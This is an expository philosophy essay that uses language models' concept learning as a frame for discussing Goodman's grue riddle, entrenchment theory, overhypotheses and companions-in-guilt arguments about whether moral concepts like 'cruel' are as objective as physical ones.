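# Goodman's entrenchment theory and the objectivity of moral concepts learned by neural networks: a companions-in-guilt argument

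## What are the new riddle of induction and a companions-in-guilt argument?

A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings, which its makers train on human writing until it predicts well how a text continues. It learns to apply "conducts electricity" to copper wire but not to rubber, and "cruel" to tormenting a dog but not to bathing one. It then applies both concepts to cases that its training text never described. Most people would call the electrical concept objective but would hesitate over the moral one, because "cruel" seems to depend on human attitudes and habits of speech.

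That reason for hesitating looks weak on the theory of prediction held by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998). He thought a word is fit for predicting new cases because people have often used it, or another word for the same things, to make predictions before. This applies to "conducts electricity" as much as to "cruel". If Goodman was right, then either the dependence on past human use does not undermine the objectivity of what a network learns about cruelty, or it also undermines the objectivity of what the network learns about copper. Deciding between these requires the new riddle of induction, which is the puzzle that led Goodman to his theory, and a style of argument that moral philosophers call "companions in guilt".

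### Green and grue

Induction is reasoning from cases we have examined to cases we have not. David Hume pointed out that no necessary connection links the two, so we cannot deduce "the next piece of copper will conduct electricity" from "every piece of copper so far has conducted electricity". He held that repeated experience gives us a habit of expecting the same result. Critics complained that this explained where predictions come from but left open whether they are justified. Goodman thought the complaint unfair. He argued that we justify rules of deduction by checking that they agree with the particular inferences we accept in practice, and that we should not ask more of rules of induction. In his view, the remaining task is to state those rules.

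The rules of induction are harder to state than Hume supposed, because only some regularities give rise to expectations. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to believe that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to believe that the other men there are. Yet "all copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same grammatical form.

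Goodman discussed the difference in terms of predicates. A predicate is a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others, and its extension is the class of things it applies to. People project a hypothesis when they adopt it after finding some of its cases true and none false, while others remain unexamined. A predicate is projectible if its observed cases give reason to expect that it will apply to unobserved ones.

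To show how deep the difficulty goes, Goodman invented a pair of predicates. Let t be some fixed time that has not yet come, say the start of the year 2050. (An early version of the puzzle, from 1946, used V-E Day.)

- **Grue** applies to things examined before t that are green, and to things not so examined that are blue.
- **Bleen** applies to things examined before t that are blue, and to things not so examined that are green.

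A grue thing need not change colour. An emerald that a jeweller examines today and that stays green forever is grue forever. A sapphire that has always been blue and that nobody digs up until 2060 is also grue. Goodman later complained that readers often got this wrong.

| The thing is | Ordinary word | Invented word |
|---|---|---|
| green, and examined before t | green | grue |
| blue, and examined before t | blue | bleen |
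| green, and not examined before t | green | bleen |
| blue, and not examined before t | blue | grue |

Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Each was also examined before t, so each is grue. A gemmologist with records of ten thousand green emeralds therefore has ten thousand true cases of "all emeralds are green", the same ten thousand true cases of "all emeralds are grue", and no false case of either. The hypotheses conflict only over emeralds that nobody examines before t, which should be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. If only true cases counted, her records would support both predictions equally. They would also support any other prediction about those emeralds, since one could replace "blue" in Goodman's definition with "red" or "transparent".

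Nobody expects the emeralds of 2060 to be blue. The riddle is to say what is wrong with "grue", and the obvious complaint is that Goodman rigged it: the definition mentions a date, and it joins two unlike conditions with an "or". Rudolf Carnap, the leading inductive logician of the time, made a refined version of this reply. He suggested, as a tentative answer, that purely qualitative properties are projectible, meaning those that one can express without naming any particular object or position. Goodman answered that whether a predicate mentions a date depends on the words one starts with. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could explain our colour words like this:

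- Green applies to things examined before t that are grue, and to things not so examined that are bleen.
- Blue applies to things examined before t that are bleen, and to things not so examined that are grue.

As the table shows, the green things are exactly the grue ones among things examined before t and the bleen ones among all other things, so the definition picks out all and only the green things. For this speaker, "green" is the word whose definition needs a date and an "or". All four definitions follow one pattern, and if we swap "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout, each pair turns into the other. A test of logical form alone therefore cannot admit "green" and exclude "grue".

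That symmetry concerns only definitions. One could still argue that green and grue differ in how we test for them, or that green things really are alike in a way that grue things are not. Goodman himself held that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". A predicate becomes entrenched through past projections of it and of any predicate with the same extension.

The puzzle also arises for predicates unrelated to colour. A rival to "cruel" can be defined as true of cruel acts examined before t and of kind acts not examined before t. Every cruel act in a model's training text falls under both predicates, so the number of examples does not favour "cruel" over its rival. A similar rival exists for "conducts electricity". A trained network nevertheless generalises in one way and not the other, and in both physics and morals something besides the number of examples must explain this.

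### Looking for companions

The phrase "companions in guilt" comes from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie denied that there are objective values. He wrote that they would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and he thought we would need an equally strange faculty to know about them. He conceded that his opponents' best move was "to look for companions in guilt", meaning other ideas that have the same fault but that nobody wants to give up. His example was the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price, who had argued that philosophers who trace all knowledge to sense experience cannot account for our ideas of number, identity, substance or inertia any better than for our idea of right. Mackie replied that philosophers should try to explain those ideas on the basis of experience, and that they should reject any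 supposed essence or necessity they could not explain this way, along with objective values.

Cowie and Rowland, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, break the strategy into two claims. By the companionship claim, the objection to morality would apply equally to some other area of thought. By the costliness claim, giving up that other area is too high a price. They illustrate with disagreement. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree about morality so widely and so stubbornly. But people also disagree about the age of the earth: the best estimates put it at about 4.5 billion years and some creationists at about 6,000, with no sign of a settlement. Neither party concludes that the earth has no age. The general form is this:

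1. If the objection to morality is sound, it discredits the companion too.
2. The companion is in good standing.
3. So the objection to morality is unsound.

The conclusion is modest. As Cowie and Rowland point out, the argument does not identify which premise of the objection is false, and it gives no positive account of morality. After hearing about the age of the earth, one may still doubt that there are moral facts, though no longer merely because people disagree. The argument can also be reversed. A philosopher who trusts the objection more than the companion can accept line 1, insist that the objection is sound, and conclude that it undermines the companion too. Mackie's answer to Price was a conditional version of this move. The encyclopedia entry *Companions in Guilt Strategy* lists this risk among the standing limitations of such arguments. The outcome then depends on whether the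 case against morality is more credible than the case for its companion.

Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments*, reviews the most common companions, which are judgements about what we should believe, about what is good for us, and about mathematics. Natural science has also served as a companion. Hilary Putnam argued that science and ethics both depend on values throughout, and that in both the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. Few people would give up physics in order to reject ethics, so the claim that we cannot reasonably reject the companion looks easy to defend. But one can keep physics while claiming less objectivity for it, and a reader of Goodman may be tempted to do so.

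Cowie and Rowland use a distinction that the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer drew in 2007 between arguments by analogy and arguments by entailment. In an argument by analogy, morality and its companion share the feature that raised the doubt about morality. The best-known example is John McDowell's comparison of values with colours. Colours depend on how creatures like us see, yet a rose does not become blue because somebody thinks it is. So judgements about things that depend on human responses can, at least in principle, still be right or wrong. Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright found the comparison strained. One clear difference is that calling a rose red only describes it, while calling an act cruel both describes it and judges it bad.

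In an argument by entailment, claims about the companion imply some moral claim. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an example from Terence Cuneo. People who assert something take on the rights and responsibilities of a speaker, and these are part of what makes their utterance an assertion. If anyone has such rights and responsibilities, there are moral facts. People do assert things, so there are moral facts. This argument would establish that moral facts exist, whereas an analogy could show only that an objection fails. But it needs a much stronger premise, and the reviewer found Jonas Olson's attack on Cuneo's account of assertion convincing.

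A defence of morality from Goodman's theory is an argument by analogy. It claims that "conducts electricity" and "cruel" are both fit for prediction because of past human use, not that "Copper conducts electricity" implies that anything is cruel. Shared features are easy to find, though, and Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, uses an invented animal to show how such comparisons go wrong. Suppose I believe in girds, silvery birds with gills that weigh 500 grams on average, and you do not. I cannot answer your doubt by saying that some vegetables also weigh 500 grams, which is an accident, or that many fish are silvery, since you never objected to the colour. It seems more relevant that fish also have gills, but gills in a fish are no mystery, and you doubted that a creature that spends its life in the air would have them. The shared feature has to be the one that raised the doubt, and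 it has to be a problem for the companion for the same reason.

The closest precedent for the appeal to Goodman is probably in Renford Bambrough's *Moral Scepticism and Moral Knowledge* (1979). Bambrough wrote that even in mathematics and physics, presenting argument and evidence depends on "shared responses between parties to the disagreement". Lillehammer grants that such comparisons work well in defence, because they give anyone who distrusts morality solely for resting on shared human responses a reason to reconsider. But he adds that the companion may still be better off if it has some further feature that morality lacks. For logic that feature might be that it is indispensable to rational thought, and for physics it is most likely experiment.

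### What "objective" means here

Lillehammer also does not count a defence of morality as a companions-in-guilt argument if it reinterprets the disputed feature as something harmless. He quotes Richard Joyce's joke about a man who doubts that unicorns exist and is shown a live rhinoceros, as if that settled the matter. The warning applies to the word "objective", which can mean at least two things that a defender of moral concepts might want to establish.

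**Mind-independence** is the more demanding sense, in which a claim is objective if nobody's attitudes, language or practices make it true. Lillehammer (2011), in *Constructivism and the Error Theory*, gives the example that cricket balls move differently when hit on the moon. That would be true even if nobody had ever played cricket or had a word for the moon, just as copper would conduct electricity in a world without physicists.

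**Shared-standard objectivity** is correctness by standards that a community holds in common and that any member can get wrong. A chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board has made a mistake even if she sincerely believes that bishops move that way, and even though people invented chess. This sort of objectivity is easy to achieve. Lillehammer imagines calling a thing "blip" if and only if he convinces you to despise it on a Tuesday. Claims about blips can then be true or false, but few would call them objective in any interesting sense. "Blip" is only one man's stipulation, but it would meet the definition if a whole village adopted the word and corrected one another's use of it. A defender who shows only that "cruel" is objective in this sense has therefore not shown much.

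Many philosophers also expect morality to give everyone reasons for action, whatever their interests. Lillehammer calls this inescapability. The wrongness of hitting people seems to give everyone a reason not to hit people, whereas the behaviour of cricket balls on the moon gives a reason for action only to someone who cares about cricket or the moon. Electrical conductivity is not inescapable in this sense, so a comparison with physics cannot by itself show that morality is.

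Moral realists, error theorists and constructivists disagree about the objectivity of morality. Realists hold that some moral claims are true and that their truth is mind-independent. Error theorists hold that people try to state truths when they make moral claims, but that no positive moral claim, such as "murder is wrong", is true. Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, and that these depend on the standpoint or practices of those who value and reason.

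Error theorists and constructivists both hold, as Lillehammer notes, that morality is something people make. Error theorists add that in moral thought we mistakenly take it to be more than that. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, describes the supposed mistake as talking as if our moral judgements sometimes correctly describe moral properties, when there are no such properties. An error theorist can still agree that "cruel" has recognised conditions of use, and that a network which applies it to bathing a dog has misapplied it, but she denies that tormenting the dog is wrong.

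## How does past use decide which predicates may be projected?

Goodman's answer, in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), starts from the predictions people have actually made. Repeated experience, which Hume had appealed to, cannot separate "green" from "grue", so Goodman also looked at repetition in language. People have made many predictions with the word "green" and none with "grue".

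### Hypotheses that are still open

The hypotheses at issue have the form "All A are B", and every A supplies one case. Goodman sorted them by what people have found out about the cases so far:

- A hypothesis is **supported** if people have found at least one of its cases true.
- It is **violated** if they have found at least one of its cases false.
- It is **exhausted** if no cases are left to examine.

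A cook has a box of six eggs and hypothesizes that all of them are fresh. Before she breaks any, the hypothesis is unsupported. After three fresh eggs it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and she can project it to the other three. If the fourth egg is rotten, the hypothesis is violated. If she breaks all six and they are fresh, it is true but exhausted, because there is nothing left to predict. We can call a hypothesis open if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

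People can project only open hypotheses, and entrenchment matters only when open hypotheses compete. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, a thesis that first argues for Goodman's solution and then attacks it, compares entrenchment to a tiebreaker. Until 1697 Europeans had seen only white swans, and "swan" and "white" both had long histories of use in prediction. That year Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia. The long history of "white" could not save "All swans are white" after that, because under Goodman's rule a violated hypothesis is never compared with its rivals.

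The same goes for emeralds. If t passes and someone digs up a new emerald that is green, "All emeralds are grue" is violated, and "All emeralds are green" no longer needs its better history to beat it. (A philosopher can always define another "grue" with a later date, and against that one the history matters again.)

On Goodman's theory, past use never protects a claim from contrary evidence. If an ordinary piece of copper failed to conduct electricity tomorrow, nobody could save "All copper conducts electricity" by pointing out how often people have used those words to make predictions. The same limit applies to anyone who uses the theory to defend moral concepts, so they need to explain what would be a counterexample to a general hypothesis about cruelty.

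### The override rule

Two open hypotheses conflict when they ascribe to some actual thing predicates that cannot both apply to it. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" conflict unless people examine every emerald before t, in which case the two hypotheses agree about all of them.

Goodman settled conflicts with one rule. A hypothesis overrides another if three conditions hold:

1. The two hypotheses conflict.
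2. The overriding hypothesis is the better entrenched.
3. The overriding hypothesis conflicts with no hypothesis that is better entrenched still.

A hypothesis contains two predicates, so two hypotheses are compared one position at a time. As Dorst summarises it, one hypothesis beats another if its predicate is significantly better entrenched in one position and at least equally well entrenched in the other. Goodman relied only on large differences in entrenchment. He had no scale for measuring it and did not think he needed one to tell "green" from "grue".

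Some years before t, the gemmologist has ten thousand green emeralds. They support both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" and violate neither, and plenty of emeralds are still in the ground, so both hypotheses are open. The hypotheses conflict because people will not have dug up every emerald by t. Both have "emerald" as their first predicate, but people have used "green" in predictions for as long as they have had the word, while nobody has ever used "grue" in one. No open hypothesis with a still better history conflicts with "All emeralds are green". It therefore overrides "All emeralds are grue" and, for the same reasons, the version that replaces "blue" with "red".

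The third condition stops an overridden hypothesis from overriding others. Suppose hypothesis A is better entrenched than B, and B is better entrenched than C. A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, but A and C are compatible. A overrides B. Without the third condition, B would still override C, even though we have rejected B and have no other reason to reject C.

The rule sorts hypotheses into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out as follows:

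| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projectible | It is open, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden | All emeralds are green |
| Unprojectible | It is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden | All swans are white; all emeralds are grue |
| Nonprojectible | It conflicts with another open hypothesis, and neither is overridden | All emeralds are grund; all emeralds are grare |

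Goodman calls a thing "grund" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is round. "Grare" has the same definition with "square" in place of "round". Every emerald on the gemmologist's record is green, so every one is both grund and grare, whatever its shape. But the hypothesis that all emeralds are grund implies that those not examined before t are round, while the hypothesis that all are grare implies that they are square.

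These two hypotheses conflict with each other, but neither conflicts with "All emeralds are green", because a green emerald can be round or square. So "green" cannot override them. Nor can "All emeralds are round", since emeralds of other shapes have already violated it. Neither "grund" nor "grare" has been projected before, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Goodman concludes that we should project neither. That seems right, since even ten thousand observations of colour are no guide to the shape of the next emerald.

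The first edition used several rules for eliminating hypotheses. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that the theory did not adequately solve the riddle. In 1970 Goodman, with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, replaced those rules with the one above. Between 1974 and 1982, Andrzej Zabludowski published a series of papers arguing that one can build, out of respectable predicates, rivals that the new rule fails to eliminate. Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied to them. Dorst calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. The dispute was over whether the rule gives the right result in contrived cases, and it did not change the basic idea of comparing histories of use.

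### What counts towards entrenchment

Goodman wrote that "green", compared with "grue", has "the more impressive biography". Only actual projections of a predicate add to its biography, so mentioning it, defining it or asking whether it applies does not entrench it. Philosophers have written "grue" many thousands of times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a bibliography on the riddle with over 300 entries. This has not entrenched the word, because none of those philosophers expects the next emerald to be blue. Projections that somebody could reasonably have made on the evidence don't count either. If they did, "grue" would have as good a record as "green", since the evidence for one has always been evidence for the other.

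A projection adds to a predicate's entrenchment whether or not the prediction comes true. Astrologers have made predictions about people born under Capricorn for two thousand years, so "born under Capricorn" has a long history of projection even though the predictions have gone badly. A reckless Capricorn violates the hypothesis "All Capricorns are cautious," but the predicate can stay entrenched, at least until people stop using it.

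It is unclear how strictly Goodman meant the restriction to projections. He admitted that his line between projective and other uses of a predicate was inexact. Dorst points to a 1960 reply in which Goodman seems to count any customary use of a word, and concludes that the restriction should not matter much. If Dorst is right, a word's common use contributes much to its entrenchment. This matters for moral words, which people use to blame and praise far more often than to predict.

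Goodman held that, strictly, classes of things become entrenched rather than words, so predicates with the same extension share their entrenchment. A French jeweller who predicts that the next emerald will be *verte* adds to the entrenchment of "green", and so does a laboratory that writes "G" for green in its notebooks. If someone learns the word "viridescent" tomorrow and takes it to apply to exactly the green things, the word is as entrenched as "green" from the start. A familiar phrase can also be poorly entrenched, such as "born on a Tuesday", which everybody understands but hardly anybody has used to make predictions.

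Differences in meaning between predicates that apply to the same things don't affect entrenchment either. W. V. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which mean different things but, as far as anyone knows, apply to the same animals. On Goodman's account, a biologist who makes predictions about creatures with hearts entrenches both phrases equally.

When a word's extension changes, its past projections do not count towards the entrenchment of the new class. This is easy to apply to "planet", which has excluded Pluto since 2006, and harder to apply to "cruel". Crowds in Elizabethan London enjoyed bear-baiting and did not think it cruel. Their predictions with the word count towards the entrenchment of our class if they misjudged what "cruel" applies to, but not if the word applied to a different class when they used it. Goodman's theory cannot settle whether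 their predictions count until we know which class their word applied to, and it has no method for finding that out.

### How new predicates inherit standing

Goodman recognized that science needs new predicates, and he gave "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" as examples of useful ones. His theory allows for them in two ways. The override rule rejects a hypothesis only when it conflicts with a better entrenched one, so the rule does not reject a hypothesis that uses a new predicate if there is no such conflict. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from what Goodman called its parents.

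One predicate is a parent of another, its offspring, if it applies to the class of things that the offspring selects. In Goodman's example, "army division" is a parent of "soldier in the 26th Division" because the soldiers in the 26th Division together make up an army division.

When Marie and Pierre Curie introduced the word "radioactive" in 1898, nobody had yet projected it. But chemists had long been predicting that physical traits found in one pure sample of an element, such as its density or melting point, would turn up in other samples. The description "things that share a physical trait" fits the class of radioactive things, just as it fits the class of magnetic things and the class of things that conduct electricity. That description had a long record of projection, so "is radioactive" may have inherited entrenchment from it. We can define "radionetic" as true of things that people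 examine before t and find radioactive, and of things not so examined that are magnetic. This predicate would have been equally new in 1898, but no well-established description of that kind fits the mixed class it selects.

Inherited entrenchment counts only when the predicates have similar earned entrenchment. A new predicate related to well-entrenched ones can therefore be preferred over another new predicate, but not over one that people have projected for centuries. New predicates can still replace old ones when observations violate the hypotheses in which the old ones appear.

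### Overhypotheses

The override rule determines which hypotheses are fit for projection but does little to rank them. We trust some projections more than others, and Goodman explained the difference by looking at more general hypotheses that bear on the one being projected. He called these overhypotheses.

Suppose a stack contains many bags of ten marbles each. You empty five bags and find that three hold only black marbles and two hold only white ones. You then draw one black marble from a sixth bag. On its own, this is weak evidence that all the marbles in that bag are black. But the first five bags all support a broader hypothesis, that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Given that support, one black marble is nearly enough to settle the colour of the other nine.

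In a different stack, each of the five bags you emptied held six white marbles and four black ones. You again draw one black marble from a sixth bag. Your direct evidence about that bag is the same as before, but it would be foolish to conclude that the rest of its marbles are black. The broader hypothesis that every bag in the stack contains both colours lowers the projectibility of the narrower hypothesis that all the marbles in the sixth bag are black.

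Goodman counts one hypothesis as an overhypothesis of another when its predicates are parents of the corresponding predicates in the other. "Bagful in this stack" applies to the contents of the sixth bag, so it is a parent of "marble in the sixth bag". "Uniform in colour" applies to the class of black things, so it is a parent of "black". An overhypothesis gives support only if it is itself projectible, and a more specific one has more influence than a vaguer one, so what you know about this stack outweighs what you know about bags of marbles in general.

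Overhypotheses also explain the difference between copper and the third sons. The many roomfuls of men we have known have nearly always been mixed in birth order, but copper is one of many pure substances whose samples have nearly always agreed in how they conduct electricity.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the marble example into mathematics. They describe each stack by two numbers. One, β, is the share of black marbles in the stack as a whole. The other, α, measures how mixed the individual bags are, and it is small when each bag is nearly uniform. In their model, the share of black marbles that we should expect in a new bag is β before we draw anything, and after one black marble it becomes

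(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

If half the marbles in the stack are black and the bags are nearly uniform in colour (say β = 0.5 and α = 0.1), drawing one black marble from a new bag raises the expected share of black marbles in that bag from 50 to about 95 per cent. If a quarter of the marbles are black and every bag is mixed (say β = 0.25 and α = 10), the same draw raises it only from 25 to about 32 per cent.

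The model also learns α and β from previous bags. When Kemp and colleagues gave it ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones, it inferred that bags are nearly uniform, and after a single black marble from a new bag it estimated that close to 100 per cent of that bag was black. When they gave it twenty mixed bags, it predicted that the new bag held more white marbles than black. A simpler model with α and β fixed in advance made the same prediction about the new bag in both cases, because data from one bag could not affect its predictions about another.

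People reason in a similar way. Kemp and colleagues recount a 1983 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and others asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unknown island tribe, a man who was brown-skinned and obese. From this one case, participants concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned, but they gave a much lower estimate of how many were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour but vary in weight. Very young children can learn such expectations through teaching. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a study in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for things that were alike in shape, and afterwards expected each new name to apply to things of the same shape.

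Kemp and colleagues say they use "overhypothesis" more loosely than Goodman did, for any abstract knowledge that fixes which narrower hypotheses a learner considers. Their model also tolerates exceptions. A single mixed bag among twenty would raise α slightly, whereas for Goodman it would violate the claim that every bagful is uniform. More importantly for Goodman's riddle, they gave the model the division of marbles into black and white from the start, along with some initial expectations about α. So the model can learn that bags tend to be uniform in colour, but it does not have to work out why marbles should be sorted by colour rather than by some grue-like scheme that would count uniform bags as mixed. Goodman's answer is again entrenchment, this time of "uniform in colour".

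### Were we lucky in our predicates?

Critics asked Goodman how the right predicates came to be entrenched. People could have formed the habit of predicting with all sorts of other words, so it seems remarkably lucky that they settled on "green" and "copper" rather than "grue" and its relatives. If the predicates were already right before people adopted them, their rightness must have some other source, and entrenchment is at best a sign of it.

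In the fourth edition of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (pp. 98–99), Goodman distinguished two meanings of the question. If the question is why the predicates fit for projection became entrenched, he denied that there was any luck to explain, because "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". Similarly, a country's oldest road is not on the customary route by luck, because people made that route customary by taking it.

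Goodman said that we do not know whether projections of entrenched predicates will turn out true. Emeralds first examined after t may be blue. If so, the hypothesis that all emeralds are green will turn out false, and the hypothesis that they are all grue may turn out true. He thought it a mistake to ask a theory of induction for any guarantee against this, because we have to decide what to project before we know the truth about unexamined cases.

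Goodman held this view for the rest of his career. In *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), he restated it in terms of right and wrong categories instead of projectible and unprojectible predicates. On this account, an inductive inference is valid if it has the correct form and uses right categories, though a valid inference can still lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Categories become right by becoming entrenched, through "inertia modified by invention", so their rightness "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". Philosophers hotly debate why some categories and not others became entrenched, but he thought his theory did not need an answer.

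Goodman had earlier put the matter more provocatively in *Problems and Projects* (1972), where he described our first selections of predicates as "chance choices sanctified by habit". He allowed that psychologists might one day explain these selections, and said this would not conflict with his theory, since it would show only that they were not a matter of chance. But he doubted that anyone would find such an explanation. To show that our minds favour projectible predicates, psychologists would need some independent feature that all such predicates share, and the lack of any such feature had created the riddle.

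Many philosophers find Goodman's reply unsatisfying. Dorst traces this to a disagreement about what the riddle asks for. Goodman wanted only an accurate statement of the rules we follow, whereas most philosophers also want to know why we are right to follow them. If someone wants a reason to expect green emeralds in 2060, Goodman's answer is that our customs of prediction lead us to expect them, which doesn't help anyone who doubts those customs.

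Dorst shows that the doubt can be aimed at Goodman's rule too. Call a hypothesis protoprojectible if it is projectible and the date is before t, or if it is unprojectible and the date is after t. Up to now, every well entrenched hypothesis that people have correctly projected has also been protoprojectible. So our record to date fits two general claims about induction equally well:

- Well entrenched hypotheses are projectible.
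- Well entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible.

After t these claims give opposite advice. If we prefer the claim containing "projectible" because that word is better entrenched, we are using Goodman's rule to choose Goodman's rule. Dorst does not think this problem is crippling, and Goodman can probably accept it, since he said from the start that there are no guarantees. But his rule is still exposed to the same riddle as every other generalisation.

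On pages 122 and 123, Goodman suggested that entrenchment matters for more than prediction. We ordinarily distinguish genuine kinds, such as copper or tigers, from made-up collections, such as things in my attic. Goodman proposed that the entrenchment of classes is "some measure of their genuineness as kinds". Roughly, two things are more alike the more specific and better entrenched the predicates that apply to both. A green emerald in a shop today and a sapphire that nobody will dig up until 2060 are both grue, but this does little to make them alike, since nobody predicts with "grue". Two emeralds are much more alike because they share better entrenched predicates.

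Goodman offered this as a prospect for later work, and "some measure" is a cautious phrase, but the proposal reverses the usual order of explanation. Most people would say that we predict with "copper" because pieces of copper are alike. On Goodman's measure, our calling them alike is explained by the predicates we have used. The measure also does not distinguish physical from moral classes. People predict with "cruel", for instance when they expect a boy who torments animals to be cruel to his younger brother, so the class of cruel acts has some standing as a kind, as the class of copper things does. Whether the two have equal standing depends on whether past use makes a class a genuine kind or only tends to follow kinds that already exist.

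## Is past use really what makes a predicate projectible?

A defence of moral concepts from Goodman's theory needs the premise that past use makes every predicate fit for prediction in the same way, whether it is "conducts electricity" or "cruel". Goodman's rule could be accurate even if that premise were false. A long record of projection might pick out the predicates we trust only as litmus paper picks out acids, while something else, such as a real likeness among conductors, makes them trustworthy. If cruel acts had no such likeness, the comparison with physics would fail. So the defence needs past use to make predicates projectible, rather than merely indicate which ones are.

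### What Goodman claimed

Goodman wanted an accurate statement of the rules that mark off the inductions we accept, and a litmus test would be enough for that. But he also wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that "the judgment of projectibility has derived from the habitual projection", and he denied that the habit came from the judgment. This explanatory claim is the election view, so his text supports the premise. However, "projectible" here means only that our practice of induction licenses a prediction.

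Goodman's case for this view depends heavily on the failure of other explanations. Dorst finds the clearest version of Goodman's argument against them in a short reply from 1960.

### Pictures of grue

In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that we can represent a projectible predicate with a single picture. A painter needs only green paint to show the colour of green things, but to show the colour of grue things she needs green paint for those examined before t and blue paint for the rest. They thought this would be true even of a painter who had grown up saying "grue".

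Goodman replied that a grue-speaker could use black and white cross-hatching for every grue thing. This is an unusual way to represent a colour, but if Barker and Achinstein allow only the usual ways, their test relies on custom, just as it would if they had appealed to the fact that ordinary language has one word for green things and needs two for grue things. Joseph Ullian added that a grue-speaker would use green paint even for the grue things that we call blue, because she matches paint to things by "sameness of schmolor" rather than sameness of colour.

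The reply fills a gap in Goodman's book, according to Dorst. Goodman had shown there that "green" needs a date in its definition if one starts from "grue" and "bleen". But we don't start from those words, so we could still mark off our projectible predicates as the ones we define without a date. The 1960 reply explains why Goodman was not satisfied with this. Its method works against many other criteria:

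1. Someone proposes a criterion that "green" meets and "grue" does not.
2. Goodman finds an unusual reading of the criterion on which "grue" meets it too.
3. The proposer insists on the customary reading.
4. Goodman concludes that custom is doing the work, so the criterion is entrenchment in a roundabout form.

Dorst tries the method on a bare list of all the projectible predicates. Even the list works only if the word "green" on it has its usual extension, though he is not sure Goodman would have gone that far. The method cannot make entrenchment itself redundant, because someone who needs custom to interpret the word "entrenched" is still relying on custom.

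Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, proposes a test related to the picture test but based on measurement. A single direct measurement must give a value with one unbroken range of uncertainty. Suppose a gemmologist examines a new emerald so close to t that she cannot tell from her clock whether t has passed. Her reading of its colour has one small range around green. In Goodman's terms, the same reading is "grue or bleen", which covers two separate ranges, so grue is not directly measurable.

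A defender of Goodman could imagine people with a sense organ for grue. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, describe someone whose sensor detects only whether things are grue, so she has to learn the date before she can work out that they are green. But her sensor has to combine information about time and colour, and an ordinary colour meter does not, which seems to be a difference in the instruments rather than in anyone's vocabulary.

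### Standards of likeness we are born with

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine looked for the source of projectibility in our minds. He thought we are born with an "innate spacing of qualities" that makes some things strike us as more alike than others before we learn any words for them. People group things in much the same way because they share this spacing. Quine also suggested that natural selection had fitted it to groupings that matter in nature, since creatures that predicted from irrelevant groupings would have done worse. On this account, the gemmologist expects the next emerald to be green because green stones look alike to her, a reaction she inherited from ancestors whom it had served well.

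Goodman gave two answers. First, if t lies in the future, "green" and "grue" have applied to the same things in every case any animal has met, so selection has had no chance to favour one over the other. Second, as in the previous section, the mind would need some independent feature by which to recognise the right predicates. With such a feature we could test projectibility directly.

The answer about selection is correct only for dates still to come. An ape that expected ripe fruit to change colour one summer would have gone hungry that summer, so selection could have removed creatures with "grue" habits whose dates have passed, but not those with later dates. A follower of Quine can reply that animals' habits don't contain dates. What an ape does when it meets a ripe fig depends on its eyes and brain, which don't keep track of the date. Goodman would ask what makes its responses this year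 and next year "the same". Much therefore depends on whether facts about what creatures do can determine which responses are the same before anyone chooses words to describe them.

### If nobody had examined the emerald

Frank Jackson (1975) suggested a test that uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose every F in our evidence also has some further feature H. Under Jackson's test, we should not project the hypothesis "All F are G" if we know that these Fs would not have been G without H.

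Let F be "emerald", G be "grue" and H be "examined before t". A green emerald in the gemmologist's records would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t, since examining an emerald does not change its colour. But a green thing that nobody examines before t is bleen, not grue, so the emerald is grue only because someone examined it before t. Jackson's test therefore rules out "All emeralds are grue" but not "All emeralds are green".

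The test depends on how "grue" is defined. Some philosophers call a thing grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before t, or blue and the time is after t. This definition does not mention examination, so an emerald that is grue today would be grue today even if nobody had looked at it. Dorst points out that Jackson's condition then cannot rule out the grue inference unless we already know that the grue hypothesis is false.

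He also applies Goodman's method to the counterfactuals in Jackson's test. On the standard account, "if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been green" is true if, among the situations where nobody examined it, the emerald is green in those most similar to ours. A grue-speaker may judge similarity differently and think that the most similar situations are ones where the emerald is blue. So the test gives the right answer only if we read "similar" in the customary way.

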